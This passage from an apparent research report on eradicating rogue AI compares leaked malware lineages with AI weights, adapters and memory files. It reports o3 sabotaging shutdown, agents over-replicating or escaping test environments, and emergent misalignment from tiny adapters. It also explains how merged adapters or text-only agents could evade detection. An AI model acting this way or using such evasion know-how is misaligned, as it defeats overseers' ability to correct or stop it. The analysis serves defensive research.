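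In March 2011 the Danish security firm CSIS found the source code of the ZeuS malware for sale on at least two underground forums. By May the complete code was available on several forums, and CSIS compiled it and confirmed that it worked, according to The Hacker News' *Complete ZeuS source code has been leaked* (2011). Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) predicted that malware writers would develop the code further.

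*New Trojan Ice IX Written Over Zeus' Ruins* (2011) reports that a programmer introduced a trojan called Ice IX to Russian-speaking criminals in late April and openly said he had based it on Zeus. He presumably got the Zeus code while it was still circulating privately, before the public leak. eWeek's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild* reports that he charged $1,800 for the finished kit. Someone also added parts of Zeus to Ramnit, a worm that had been spreading since at least January 2010, so the leak strengthened existing malware as well as producing new families.

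Softpedia reports that Citadel, another kit derived from Zeus, operated for at least a year and a half before Microsoft announced in June 2013 that Citadel's control servers had been seized. ThreatDown's *The life and death of the ZeuS Trojan* also lists Panda Banker, Terdot, Floki and Sphinx as Zeus variants.

ThreatDown's list also includes GameOver Zeus, one of the best-known successors, but the leak probably did not cause it. Bogachev, the original author of Zeus, had not really retired. According to the encyclopedia article *Gameover ZeuS*, he had stopped selling the kit widely and started selling access to a private version to fewer customers. GameOver Zeus, which appeared in September 2011, was an update of that private version.

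### Ten years of Mirai

Mirai infected routers, cameras and similar devices and joined them into a botnet, a network of machines that its operators could order to flood a website with traffic. It infected more than 600,000 devices at its peak, according to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Its creators released the source code in 2016. They pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2017, but by then other people were using the code. Satori, a Mirai-based botnet that researchers identified late that year, soon infected over 260,000 routers, according to Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm*.

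KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes Aisuru, a botnet that set traffic records in 2025, as built on the leaked Mirai code. In 2016, Mirai hit Krebs's site with 620 gigabits of traffic per second, a record at the time. On 6 October 2025, Aisuru reached 29.6 terabits per second, nearly 48 times as much, with about half as many devices as Mirai had at its peak. Dobbins (2025), in *ASERT Threat Summary*, writes that Aisuru kept Mirai's main methods of flooding a target and that its developers added other methods and a service that relays customers' traffic through infected devices in people's homes.

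Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices, clearly grew out of the Aisuru criminal operation in late 2025, but how much of Mirai's code it still contains is uncertain. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security laboratory XLab, suggests that the attackers first reused Aisuru's code and then designed a new program, probably because security products recognised the old one too easily. Pulsedive, however, says that Kimwolf uses a modified version of Aisuru's attack functions.

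Other criminals still use the original code directly. Evooo1Bot, active since July 2026, takes its attack engine from Mirai's public source code and adds encrypted communication, password guessing and a tool for stealing login details, according to ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026).

Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) reports that Mirai made up 92.9% of the unique malware files that the security company Zscaler found aimed at its customers' connected devices in the year to August 2026. That share probably exaggerates Mirai's dominance, because a group that often recompiles its program produces many unique files. But people were still using the code ten years after its release.

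### Takedowns that free machines for rivals

In August 2025, US authorities charged the alleged operator of Rapper Bot, a competitor of Aisuru, and seized its control servers. Aisuru's operators quickly took over many of the freed devices. Dobbins, an engineer at the network company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity that even a cleaned device is generally reinfected within minutes of being plugged back in.

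Removing one botnet can therefore help another. In the earlier formula for hardware controls, closing off a fraction c of the available machines multiplies R by (1 − c). A dominant botnet can close off machines too, if it keeps rivals out of them. Suppose that a new botnet would have an R of 2 if all vulnerable devices were free, but that an established one holds 60% of them:

R while the established botnet holds its devices = 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

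The newcomer dies out, but if the police then dismantle the established botnet without securing the devices, the newcomer's R rises to 2 and it spreads. These figures are invented, and the effect would be smaller in practice because real botnets also remove each other's malware from machines. The remedy is to secure the devices when removing the malware, as vaccination protects a person from infection where treatment alone may not.

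A larger operation followed in March 2026, when authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted the servers behind the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which also reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

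By then several new botnets had copied Kimwolf's way of spreading, which reached devices behind a home router's protection. In January a security firm had disclosed the weakness Kimwolf used, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat. The new botnets apparently needed the idea more than the code, so locking up the source code would not have stopped them. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* adds that researchers were documenting another Mirai-based botnet at nearly the same time as the March operation.

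Evidence that the takedowns reduced attacks is mixed. The security company Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. ITPro's *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* gives much of the credit to law enforcement, including the March operation, though the strongest attacks had become stronger. Netscout counted more than 9.1 million attacks worldwide in the same six months, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier. The largest attacks increased by 1,286%, according to Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026), and operators linked to Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and their successors caused much of the increase.

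Both counts include more than two months before the March operation, so neither isolates the operation's effect. At best, the takedowns have achieved what Dowdle calls control, and the authorities have to keep repeating them.

### Babuk and the evidence of descent

Criminals used a program called Babuk to encrypt victims' files and demand money to unlock them. Security researchers first described Babuk in January 2021. In September, one of its operators leaked the source code, according to SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware*. The leak badly damaged the original group, but it gave other criminals a program for attacking ESXi, VMware software that lets one server run many virtual computers. An attacker who encrypts an ESXi server can disable all its virtual computers at once.

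Few people seemed to be using the leaked code in early 2022. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* later traced to it ten ransomware families that appeared from mid-2022 to mid-2023. Someone who checked for successors six months after the leak might have concluded that it had done little harm.

SentinelOne's researchers first compiled the leaked Babuk code to get a reference copy to compare with suspicious programs. They found candidates by searching for an ungrammatical message in the code, "Doesn't encrypted files". Two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so finding it is good evidence that a program descends from Babuk. The researchers then compared the programs' functions, variable names, file names and encryption.

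| Program | What it shares with Babuk | SentinelOne's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Play | File-search method, encryption and the name of the finished program | Descended from Babuk |
| Mario | File-search and encryption functions, and the default name of the ransom note | Descended from Babuk |
| Conti's test version | File-search function with the same variable names | Related, but more mature |
| RHKRC, which resembles REvil's ransomware | Many function names, but different encryption | Related to Babuk, but the link to REvil is unproven |
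| ESXiArgs | An open-source encryption component | Little similarity, despite reports that it came from Babuk |

The ESXiArgs case shows why analysts should discount components that anyone can download when judging whether two programs are related. Two programs that use the same public encryption library may have nothing else in common.

REvil was using its own ESXi ransomware in June 2021, three months before Babuk's code leaked, so that version cannot have come from the leak. SentinelOne suggests that Babuk, Conti and REvil may have hired the same developer, or that criminals had shared code earlier. Similar code shows that two programs are related, but may not show which came first or how the code passed between the groups.

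Shared code is also poor evidence that the same people are responsible, particularly after a leak. XLab linked the Kimwolf and Aisuru botnets by looking at how their operators worked. It found Android packages for both signed with the same certificate, and a download script that installed both. XLab thought it unlikely that someone outside the group had bought or stolen Aisuru's code, because the newer Aisuru samples still reported to a server the group had used before.

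### Why the number of families depends on names

Security Affairs' *Leaked source code of Babuk ransomware used by 10 different ransomware families* gives SentinelOne's result as both ten families and nine gangs. Both figures could be correct, since one gang can operate more than one family, but they are easy to mistake for two counts of the same thing.

Security companies have no common rule for how much a program must change before it counts as a new malware family, so counting names can overstate the number of botnets. XLab's *Botnets Never Die* follows one botnet under three names. It first used the name AISURU, XLab named an updated version "kitty", and its developers then hid a request in the code for researchers to call it AIRASHI.

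A single name can also cover botnets or groups that may be separate. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists a 2020 report on a Mirai variant called Aisuru with reports on the botnet that XLab first described in 2024. In 2025 two groups, Skywave and Bjorka, promoted attacks under the name Babuk Locker 2.0, according to Allender and Sirokova (2025). A familiar name may attract attention or frighten victims, so investigators can infer little about the code from it. Conversely, NETSCOUT found that the botnets known as Eleven11 and RapperBot shared control infrastructure, which suggests that they may have been one operation.

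Automatic methods avoid some of these problems, but researchers still have to choose how similar samples must be to be grouped together. Pulsedive reports that Ya Liu and Hui Wang sorted more than 21,000 Mirai samples into 116 branches. A stricter threshold would have produced more branches from the same samples.

Counts are also likely to miss the most skilled users of leaked code. SentinelOne notes that groups with fewer resources are less likely to change Babuk's code significantly, which makes their programs easy to recognise. A better programmer might learn from the leak how to attack ESXi servers and then write a program that analysts would never connect with Babuk.

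Anyone trying to end a rogue AI lineage would have the same trouble counting. A copy with an adapter or further training might still belong to the lineage, and officials would need a rule for deciding when it did. Comparing fingerprints or weights would sometimes answer the question, but investigators would have to obtain the file first. That could be harder than with a botnet, which leaves its program on every infected device, because a model on a hidden server might expose only its messages.

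### Emotet and LockBit

The Emotet malware returned after a police takedown even though its source code had not leaked publicly. It spread through spam emails and installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. In January 2021 an international police operation took over its servers and arrested two people, according to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team. On 25 April the German police used the captured servers to uninstall Emotet from infected machines. This effectively wiped out the botnet, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, but it returned in November.

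Emotet came back through TrickBot, a separate botnet it had often helped to spread. Cisco Talos researchers saw TrickBot's control servers order infected computers to download a new version of Emotet. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues point out that TrickBot was available because it had survived an attempt to disrupt it in October 2020. NetSec.news reported that at least 246 infected devices were soon serving as Emotet control servers, and that the criminals had probably rebuilt their infrastructure from scratch.

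Emotet's return closely matches the central problem of this report. Defenders had removed nearly every running copy, but someone had kept the code and wanted to use it again, and they restarted quickly by using machines that another criminal operation had already infected. The months of inactivity before then did not show that Emotet was gone. Probably only a few people held the code, so arresting all of them might have prevented its return.

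After malware leaks publicly, seizing a gang's servers no longer stops everyone who can use it. In September 2022, someone leaked the builder for the LockBit ransomware. A builder produces finished ransomware with the user's own settings, so it takes much less skill to use than source code. Police in several countries seized the LockBit gang's servers in February 2024, about 17 months after the leak. The seizure could hurt the gang and the partners who relied on its servers, but outsiders who had downloaded the builder could make ransomware without them.

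### How far the comparison with weights holds

Published weights are more like the LockBit builder than like source code, because people can run them with general-purpose inference software without understanding how they work. A programmer can read source code, repair it and move a useful part into another program, as someone did when they added Zeus code to Ramnit. It is harder to move a skill from one model's weights into an unrelated model, although further training can change what a model does.

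The malware record probably overstates how often people would restart a model in a way that leads to rogue AI. SentinelOne's Alex Delamotte said that the Babuk leak let "actors of all skill levels" take part in attacks on ESXi servers, according to SC Media. Those people already had a reason to want ransomware, because victims pay, and the leak only made it easier to start. But an AI that escaped a criminal's control would stop earning them money. The record is also skewed toward leaks that people reused, such as Zeus, Mirai and Babuk, because leaked malware that nobody wanted attracts few reports.

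Leaks can also help defenders. Researchers used Babuk's leaked source code to release a free decryption tool about two months after the leak. Researchers with a rogue model's weights could test defences against it and look for inputs that make it fail. However, a model has no equivalent of a single decryption key that undoes the damage.

The clearest difference between Mirai and rogue AI is the hardware they need. Mirai runs on the camera or router it infects, so each captured device immediately adds to the botnet. Most AI models are too big for one such device. Zhou and Freeman's test used a group of fifteen TV boxes to hold one copy of a model. At that ratio, 1.8 million Kimwolf devices could hold 120,000 copies, all very slow. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Zhou and Freeman still advise people to "prepare to deal with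 a world where they are here to stay".

A rogue AI would be more adaptable than leaked malware, which stayed useful because people kept working on it. Programmers gave Mirai's successors new ways to break in, and Kimwolf's operators replaced code that security products could detect. Without this work, the malware would have kept trying the same attacks, as old worms still do on unpatched machines. A capable model could do some of the work itself, like the worm that planned a separate attack for each computer, so arresting its operator would do less to slow it down.

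## What would have to be erased to end a rogue AI

Each of Mirai's successors ran from a program that contained most of what made it dangerous. A rogue AI agent may instead depend on several files: the weights of a base model, an adapter that changes how the model behaves, and text files that hold the agent's instructions and memories. Any of these could be what makes the agent act against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Defenders need to know which file is responsible, which might be a terabyte of weights or a text file smaller than a photograph, because they have to erase its copies.

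### Character in the base weights

If a developer's own training gives a model rogue tendencies, every full copy of its weights carries them. OpenAI acted on this assumption after the Hugging Face attack, when it locked down the checkpoints of a whole experimental model family. Defenders then need to look for only one kind of file, which is usually large.

Further training can also spread harmful behaviour through all the weights of an existing model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. When they repeatedly asked it eight open-ended questions, an AI judge rated about 22% of its answers misaligned, meaning coherent but harmful or hostile. After training on good medical advice, the figure was about 1%. Such training produces a new file as large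 as the original, so defenders would have to find every copy of the altered model and tell it apart from ordinary copies.

Even an ordinary copy of a model may contain part of what produces misaligned behavior. Drake and Eberstadt compared a model's internal activity during misaligned and aligned answers and called the difference between them a persona direction. They could detect this pattern in the base model, before its developer had trained it to be an assistant. When they added the pattern to a related model, 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added random patterns. Suppressing it in a model trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

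That last result suggests that defenders might erase the character from a model and keep the rest, but the method is unreliable, and defenders can use it only on copies they hold. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took a similar direction from a model trained on insecure code and suppressed it in one trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned.

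### Character in a small adapter

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. They trained models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it affected about 20% of answers from GPT-4o, about 50% from the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% from an open-weight Qwen coding model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training presented the insecure code as educational.

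For the Qwen model, Betley's team trained an adapter and left the original weights alone. They used a version of a common method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA takes a matrix W with d rows and k columns and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

new W = W + scale × B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the adapter's rank. Training then adjusts only r × (d + k) numbers per matrix (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026, *How Low Can You Go*). For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, a rank-1 adapter has 10,240 numbers, while the matrix itself has about 26 million.

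Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of four ranks on insecure code, using the 32-billion-parameter model. The table lists their results with approximate file sizes. These sizes are estimated from the model's dimensions, assuming the adapter covers all the model's main matrices and uses two bytes per number.

| Rank | Size of the adapter | Share of the base model's 65 GB | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
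| 1 | 17 MB | 0.03% | 10.4% |
| 8 | 134 MB | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 32 | 537 MB | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.1 GB | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The smallest adapter had the largest effect. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on the same data, only about 0.3% of answers were misaligned. They suggest that a small adapter has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a harmful tendency the model already has. This pattern may not hold widely, since the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and with bad medical advice the effect was strong even when all the weights could change.

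Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model using other training data, a set of risky financial advice, and a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter on one 5,000-by-14,000 matrix would contain 19,000 numbers and take up 38 kilobytes. The base model, at about 28 gigabytes, would be more than 700,000 times as large.

Adapters can be smaller still. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% accuracy on a set of maths problems by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Those numbers only set the strength of fixed random adjustments, so they are useless without the base model and the recipe for the adjustments. The result also doesn't show that a rogue character would fit in 26 bytes, because the emergent misalignment experiments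 all trained on examples, while Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They found that training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger.

Erasing an adapter may not help for long if someone still has the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that training a misaligned adapter took roughly 20 to 75 minutes on one data-centre GPU. Cheaper hardware may eventually be enough. Kulkarni and colleagues tuned very small adapters, some with only one number, by trying different values and scoring the model's answers, which takes no more memory than running the model. Their method worked on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, though they too tested only mathematics.

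Researchers disagree about how much of a character an adapter can carry. Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data and does not turn the model into an evil persona. They asked models trained on harmful data 822 questions and found that answers became less evil as the questions moved further from the training material (an average correlation of −0.73). Rewriting the same harmful content in a different format roughly halved the effect. Rao and colleagues also found emergent misalignment brittle. About 40 examples of good financial advice at first seemed to cure their model permanently, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones. After matching the lengths, the researchers could make the model misaligned again.

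These experiments graded answers to questions and did not test whether a model would hide, copy itself or pursue a plan for weeks. They show that a very small file can make a model much more harmful. A persistent rogue agent would probably need more than that, and text could supply some of the rest.

### Character in text that any model can read

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, relies on a language model for its reasoning and reads its personality and instructions from text files. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, published that March, warns that such an agent could spread by copying only these files, about 50 kilobytes in total, since anyone can download the rest of the program. The agent's history and to-do lists might bring the total to a megabyte.

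The essay begins with a harmless example in which Alice creates an agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her cloud account to create a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies over its personality files and starts the program. Two agents with the same personality are now running. The copy becomes dangerous if nobody is supervising it, particularly if it can find free hosting or earn enough to pay for its own server.

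An ordinary model will often play a bad character if its prompt asks it to. To select their test questions, Li and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to be evil and asked it 2,000 questions. Without any change to its weights, its answers to 822 of them (41%) scored above 50 out of 100 for evilness. Models trained on harmful data tended to behave better on topics distant from that data, but models instructed to play an evil role showed no such tendency. A page of text may therefore make a model behave badly across a wider range of topics than an adapter does, although a model with stronger safety training might refuse the role.

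*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as copying the model weights, application code and software environment to other machines. An agent copied this way can keep working after its original provider cuts it off. BobClaw copies only its text files, so its copy would stop as soon as it lost access to every suitable model, but it can move far more easily because the files upload in about a second.

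The copying in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was closer to starting extra copies of a service than to escaping. They put models in charge of services on a managed computer cluster, where one command starts more copies. In a test with an overloaded service, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in all ten trials. Qwen made 66 in total and exceeded what the task needed every time, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded it. Over half of the 21 models in the study had a marked tendency to make too many copies. These results are a good reason to limit what agents may do on a cluster, but they provide little evidence about whether agents could copy their weights out of one.

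*Personality Self-Replicators* describes several ways to stop an agent that spreads as text:

- Hosting companies can shut down its servers, if they can find them.
- Model providers can refuse to answer its requests.
- Financial companies can block its payments, though cryptocurrency makes this harder.
- Defenders can exploit security flaws in the agent program until its developers fix them.

In March 2026, the essay judged that only the most sophisticated models could run such an agent for long. Refusal by model providers looked like the strongest option then, because the few companies that offered those models could have cut the agent off together. Refusal is probably less effective now, because Kimi K3 performs well as a coding agent and anyone with the right servers can run it. Once an agent can switch to an open-weight model on a machine that no provider controls, providers can't stop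 it by refusing its requests.

The text also changes. An agent may add notes to its own files, and copies whose notes help them survive will become more common. After many such edits, defenders could no longer recognise the agent by its files' fingerprints and might not agree on which sentences made it rogue. The essay compares these agents to computer viruses and describes them as less dangerous than models that copy their own weights. It also warns that they could become very difficult, or even impossible, to stop once they start to evolve.

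### When stolen weights are not the whole agent

If an agent consists of weights, memory and instructions, a copy of the weights alone may not be the same agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, question the common assumption that a model has escaped whenever its weights have. Their concern is legal responsibility, since a court cannot deter an AI agent by penalizing a different one.

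One account of what makes something a single agent draws on John Locke's theory of persons. On this view, beliefs and desires belong to the same individual if they work together to produce action. A single AI agent is then any collection of models, running copies and memories that pursues one coherent set of goals. Seventeen copies of a model working on a shared plan might be one agent, while two copies with identical weights but conflicting goals would be two.

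Arbel and colleagues give two reasons why stolen weights might not amount to an escape. The agent's goals may depend on memories or other running copies that stayed behind. The goals may instead refer to the agent itself, just as someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. The original would then gain nothing from a copy's success, because the copy would be a separate agent with its own goals.

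Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own, although a change in wording can also affect a model's behaviour for other reasons.

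A rogue AI that cares about its copies has a reason to hide some before a shutdown. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models, but as Arbel and colleagues point out, this gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown only if what the company preserves shares the agent's goals.

For eradication, whether a system descends from the rogue AI is a more useful test than whether it is the same agent. A copy of stolen weights could cause just as much damage even if a philosopher judged it to be a new agent, so it would still count as part of the rogue lineage. But officials who tracked only weights could miss a case that the psychological account of identity covers. A rogue agent might keep its notes and goals but replace its model with a newer one from another company. The old and new systems would share no weights, yet the same campaign of fraud or hacking would continue.

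### One rogue agent in three files

Suppose that a rogue agent consists of three files. The first is an open-weight base model with 32 billion parameters, which takes up about 65 gigabytes and which thousands of companies use for lawful work. The second is a 50-megabyte adapter that makes the model deceptive and unwilling to be shut down. The third is a one-megabyte memory file that holds the agent's plans, its passwords and the addresses of its hidden servers.

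The table shows what would be left if defenders managed to destroy every copy of a file.

| Destroyed | What remains | What someone could restart |
|---|---|---|
| Memory file | Base model and adapter | An agent with the same tendencies but no knowledge of its plans, passwords or servers |
| Adapter | Base model and memory file | An ordinary model reading a rogue agent's notes, which it might follow or refuse |
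| Base model | Adapter and memory file | Nothing, until someone finds another model that can use the notes |
| Adapter and memory file | Base model | An ordinary model |

Losing the memory file would set the agent back without ending it. The agent would have to find new servers and money and relearn what earlier copies had noted down. Such notes made a large difference in Anthropic's replication tests. But the agent would still be deceptive and belong to the original lineage.

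Destroying the adapter would do more, though the result depends on the base model's safety training and on what the notes contain. A well-trained model might refuse to continue if the notes read like a record of crimes, but it might carry on without recognising the purpose if they read like an ordinary list of jobs. Someone could also train a replacement adapter in about an hour, perhaps on the agent's old conversations if the memory file had kept them.

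The adapter would be almost useless without the base model, because it consists of changes to that model's weights, and the corresponding weights in an unrelated model have different functions. It might still work on a closely related model, such as a version of the same base model that another company had trained further, so defenders would have to delete those models as well. The memory file would still be usable after that, because any capable model can read text.

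Someone could also merge the adapter into the base model, as *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* did in one part. The rogue character would then be in a single 65-gigabyte file of the same size and shape as the ordinary model. Defenders searching for the 50-megabyte adapter would miss it.

The original agent needs all three files, so defenders could in principle target whichever is easiest to destroy, but the base model is not a realistic choice. No known attempt to withdraw a popular open model has removed it from circulation, and defenders would have to ask thousands of companies to give up a model that had caused them no problems. The base model is a shared host, as cattle were for rinderpest. Vaccination made it unnecessary to destroy the cattle, but a developer has no equivalent way to protect copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. Other rogue agents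 could also arise from the same base model, each starting a new lineage.

Defenders would have to concentrate on the adapter and the memory file, which are much harder to find than the weights of a large model. Over a one-gigabit connection, the base model takes nearly nine minutes to copy and the adapter takes 0.4 seconds. Network monitoring that flags unusually large transfers would not detect the adapter, and the agent could openly download the base model from a public site once it reached its destination.

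## Who would restart a stored copy

Restarting a stored copy requires loading the weights, supplying the hardware and giving the model its first instruction. One person with a suitable computer can do all of this, as can a company or a government. Another AI system or an automatic trigger might also restart a copy, and defenders would then have no person to persuade or deter.

The earlier model of rogue AI gave every stored copy the same 1% chance of being restarted each year, but most people who hold a copy would never run a dangerous AI. A few cases since 2023 give some idea of who might.

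### Criminals and provocateurs

Criminals have already reused an old open model. WormGPT, a chatbot for writing malware, went on sale in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend* reports that it was based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and cost 60 euros a month or 550 a year. One of its developers told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid so far. Even if all of them had bought a full year, sales would have totaled only 110,000 euros. "I don't do this for money," he said, adding that the project had seemed interesting. His claim may be self-serving, but such low sales make it believable.

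Sophos searched four criminal forums and marketplaces and found a lot of scepticism about AI tools, including claims that some of WormGPT's imitators were scams.

A provocateur may want an agent that escapes control, even though a criminal would earn nothing from one. Know Your Meme reports that on 5 April 2023 a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of an AI agent whose goals included destroying humanity and establishing global dominance. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model prompt itself, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Its first plan, according to Futurism, was to search Google for the most destructive weapons and write an article about them. It also posted tweets and tried unsuccessfully to recruit other AI tools.

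ChaosGPT was not a rogue AI in the sense used here, because it pursued the goals its user had given it and the user could stop it. A commenter in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, thought it would end when someone switched off the laptop. OpenAI could also have cut off its access to GPT-3.5. Neither limit would apply if someone started a capable open-weight model on a rented server and left it running. The experiment was harmless because the model was weak, and someone repeating it as a joke could now choose a much stronger one.

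### People attached to a model

The campaign to save GPT-4o shows how strongly people can want a retired model back. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and retired it again on 13 February 2026. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (IThome, 2026) reports that campaigners called the figure too low because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users could not choose GPT-4o.

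Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. The table combines Wu's count of accounts with figures from IThome, Quiroz-Gutierrez and a campaign update in Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (2026).

| What people did | How many |
|---|---|
| Chose GPT-4o each day shortly before its retirement | About 100,000 (estimate) |
| Signed the main petition to keep it available | 23,930 by October 2026 |
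| Posted under #keep4o | 6,270 accounts |
| Signed a petition for the weights | 1,234 on one by 14 February 2026, 472 on another by October |
| Attended a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters | Just over 30 |

Most campaigners wanted OpenAI to keep running the model for them. Wu found 11,613 posts that asked for access and 976 that asked for long-term preservation or a way to use the model independently. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking the results, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. Demand for the weights grew as other hopes failed. The #keep4o community asked for text-only weights in a press release about the February retirement. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version under an open licence or, failing that, to promise not to delete the model.

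Affection was only one of the motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment, such as describing GPT-4o as a companion, in 27% of 1,482 posts. Other users had built their work around the model or objected to losing the choice of which model to use.

Since OpenAI never published the weights, fans could not restart GPT-4o themselves, but some tried to recreate it. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who set up their own versions through OpenAI's paid developer service and used the original model to train them. Futurism's *As OpenAI Pulls Down the Controversial GPT-4o* reports that others published "training kits" for giving different models GPT-4o's personality. Hobbyists had earlier trained a version of Llama 2, called *Free Sydney*, to imitate Sydney, the excitable persona of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot. Admirers of a rogue AI could imitate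 it too, even if every copy of its weights were gone.

Warnings may not deter people who miss a model. A service called just4o.chat requires users to accept risks that include psychological manipulation and addiction, and some GPT-4o users urged OpenAI to add waivers if that would keep the model available. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If a well-liked model went rogue, some users might refuse to believe the accusations and restart it out of loyalty.

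### Researchers, accidents and states

Researchers would probably restart a captured rogue AI more often than anyone else, because they would need to run it to test defences. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments for one study of self-replication. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 open-weight models that other people had altered to remove their safety training.

A contained experiment counts as a return of rogue AI only if the system escapes. If laboratories worldwide ran 1,000 such experiments a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape, they would cause one escape per decade on average. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's agents did get out of a test environment in 2026, and poliovirus has escaped from well-run vaccine plants.

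An administrator could restart a rogue agent by accident when restoring a server from a backup without examining what was on it. No such case is known, but the possibility deserves attention because a backup may hold the weights, the adapter and the memory files together, whereas a model downloaded from a public site usually comes with only the weights.

There is better evidence that people run models carelessly. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless someone changes a setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 computers in 130 countries where Ollama was open to the whole internet. Nearly half offered models that could use tools, such as by executing code. A stranger can send instructions to a model on one of these computers and have it run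 on the owner's hardware, using weights the owner has already downloaded.

States could afford to run even the largest models, and criminal penalties would do little to restrain them. No state is publicly known to have revived a dangerous model that others had tried to suppress. According to SentinelLABS, leading AI companies have reported state-sponsored groups using their commercial services, which suggests that states use ordinary models when these are good enough. An old rogue model might still appeal to a government that wanted to hide its role in an attack, because thousands of other people could have restarted the same model.

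### Ordinary models and rogue agents

Most people who load old weights want an ordinary assistant and get one. The computers in SentinelLABS's scan overwhelmingly ran a few well-known model families, above all Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. At least 201 of the computers, or about one in 870, used standard prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules.

This is the nearest available measure of how many people with risky intentions run models, but it is a poor one. The scan covered only some of the prompts, so the true number is higher. People can also download a model with its safety training already removed, and then they need no special prompt. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* drew on 8,608 online collections of such models. On the other hand, a person who wants a chatbot to write erotica or swear may use the same prompt as a criminal, and neither is trying to release an agent that nobody controls.

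If the rogue character is in the base weights rather than in an adapter or a memory file, a person who only wants help with homework could start a rogue system by mistake. The restart rate would then depend on the model's general popularity, and defenders would need to warn ordinary users as well as watch for malicious ones.

### How rare motives add up

Even very unusual motives produce regular restarts when many people hold copies. Suppose that 100,000 people have all the files of a rogue agent, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of restarting it in a given year:

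expected restarts per year = 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

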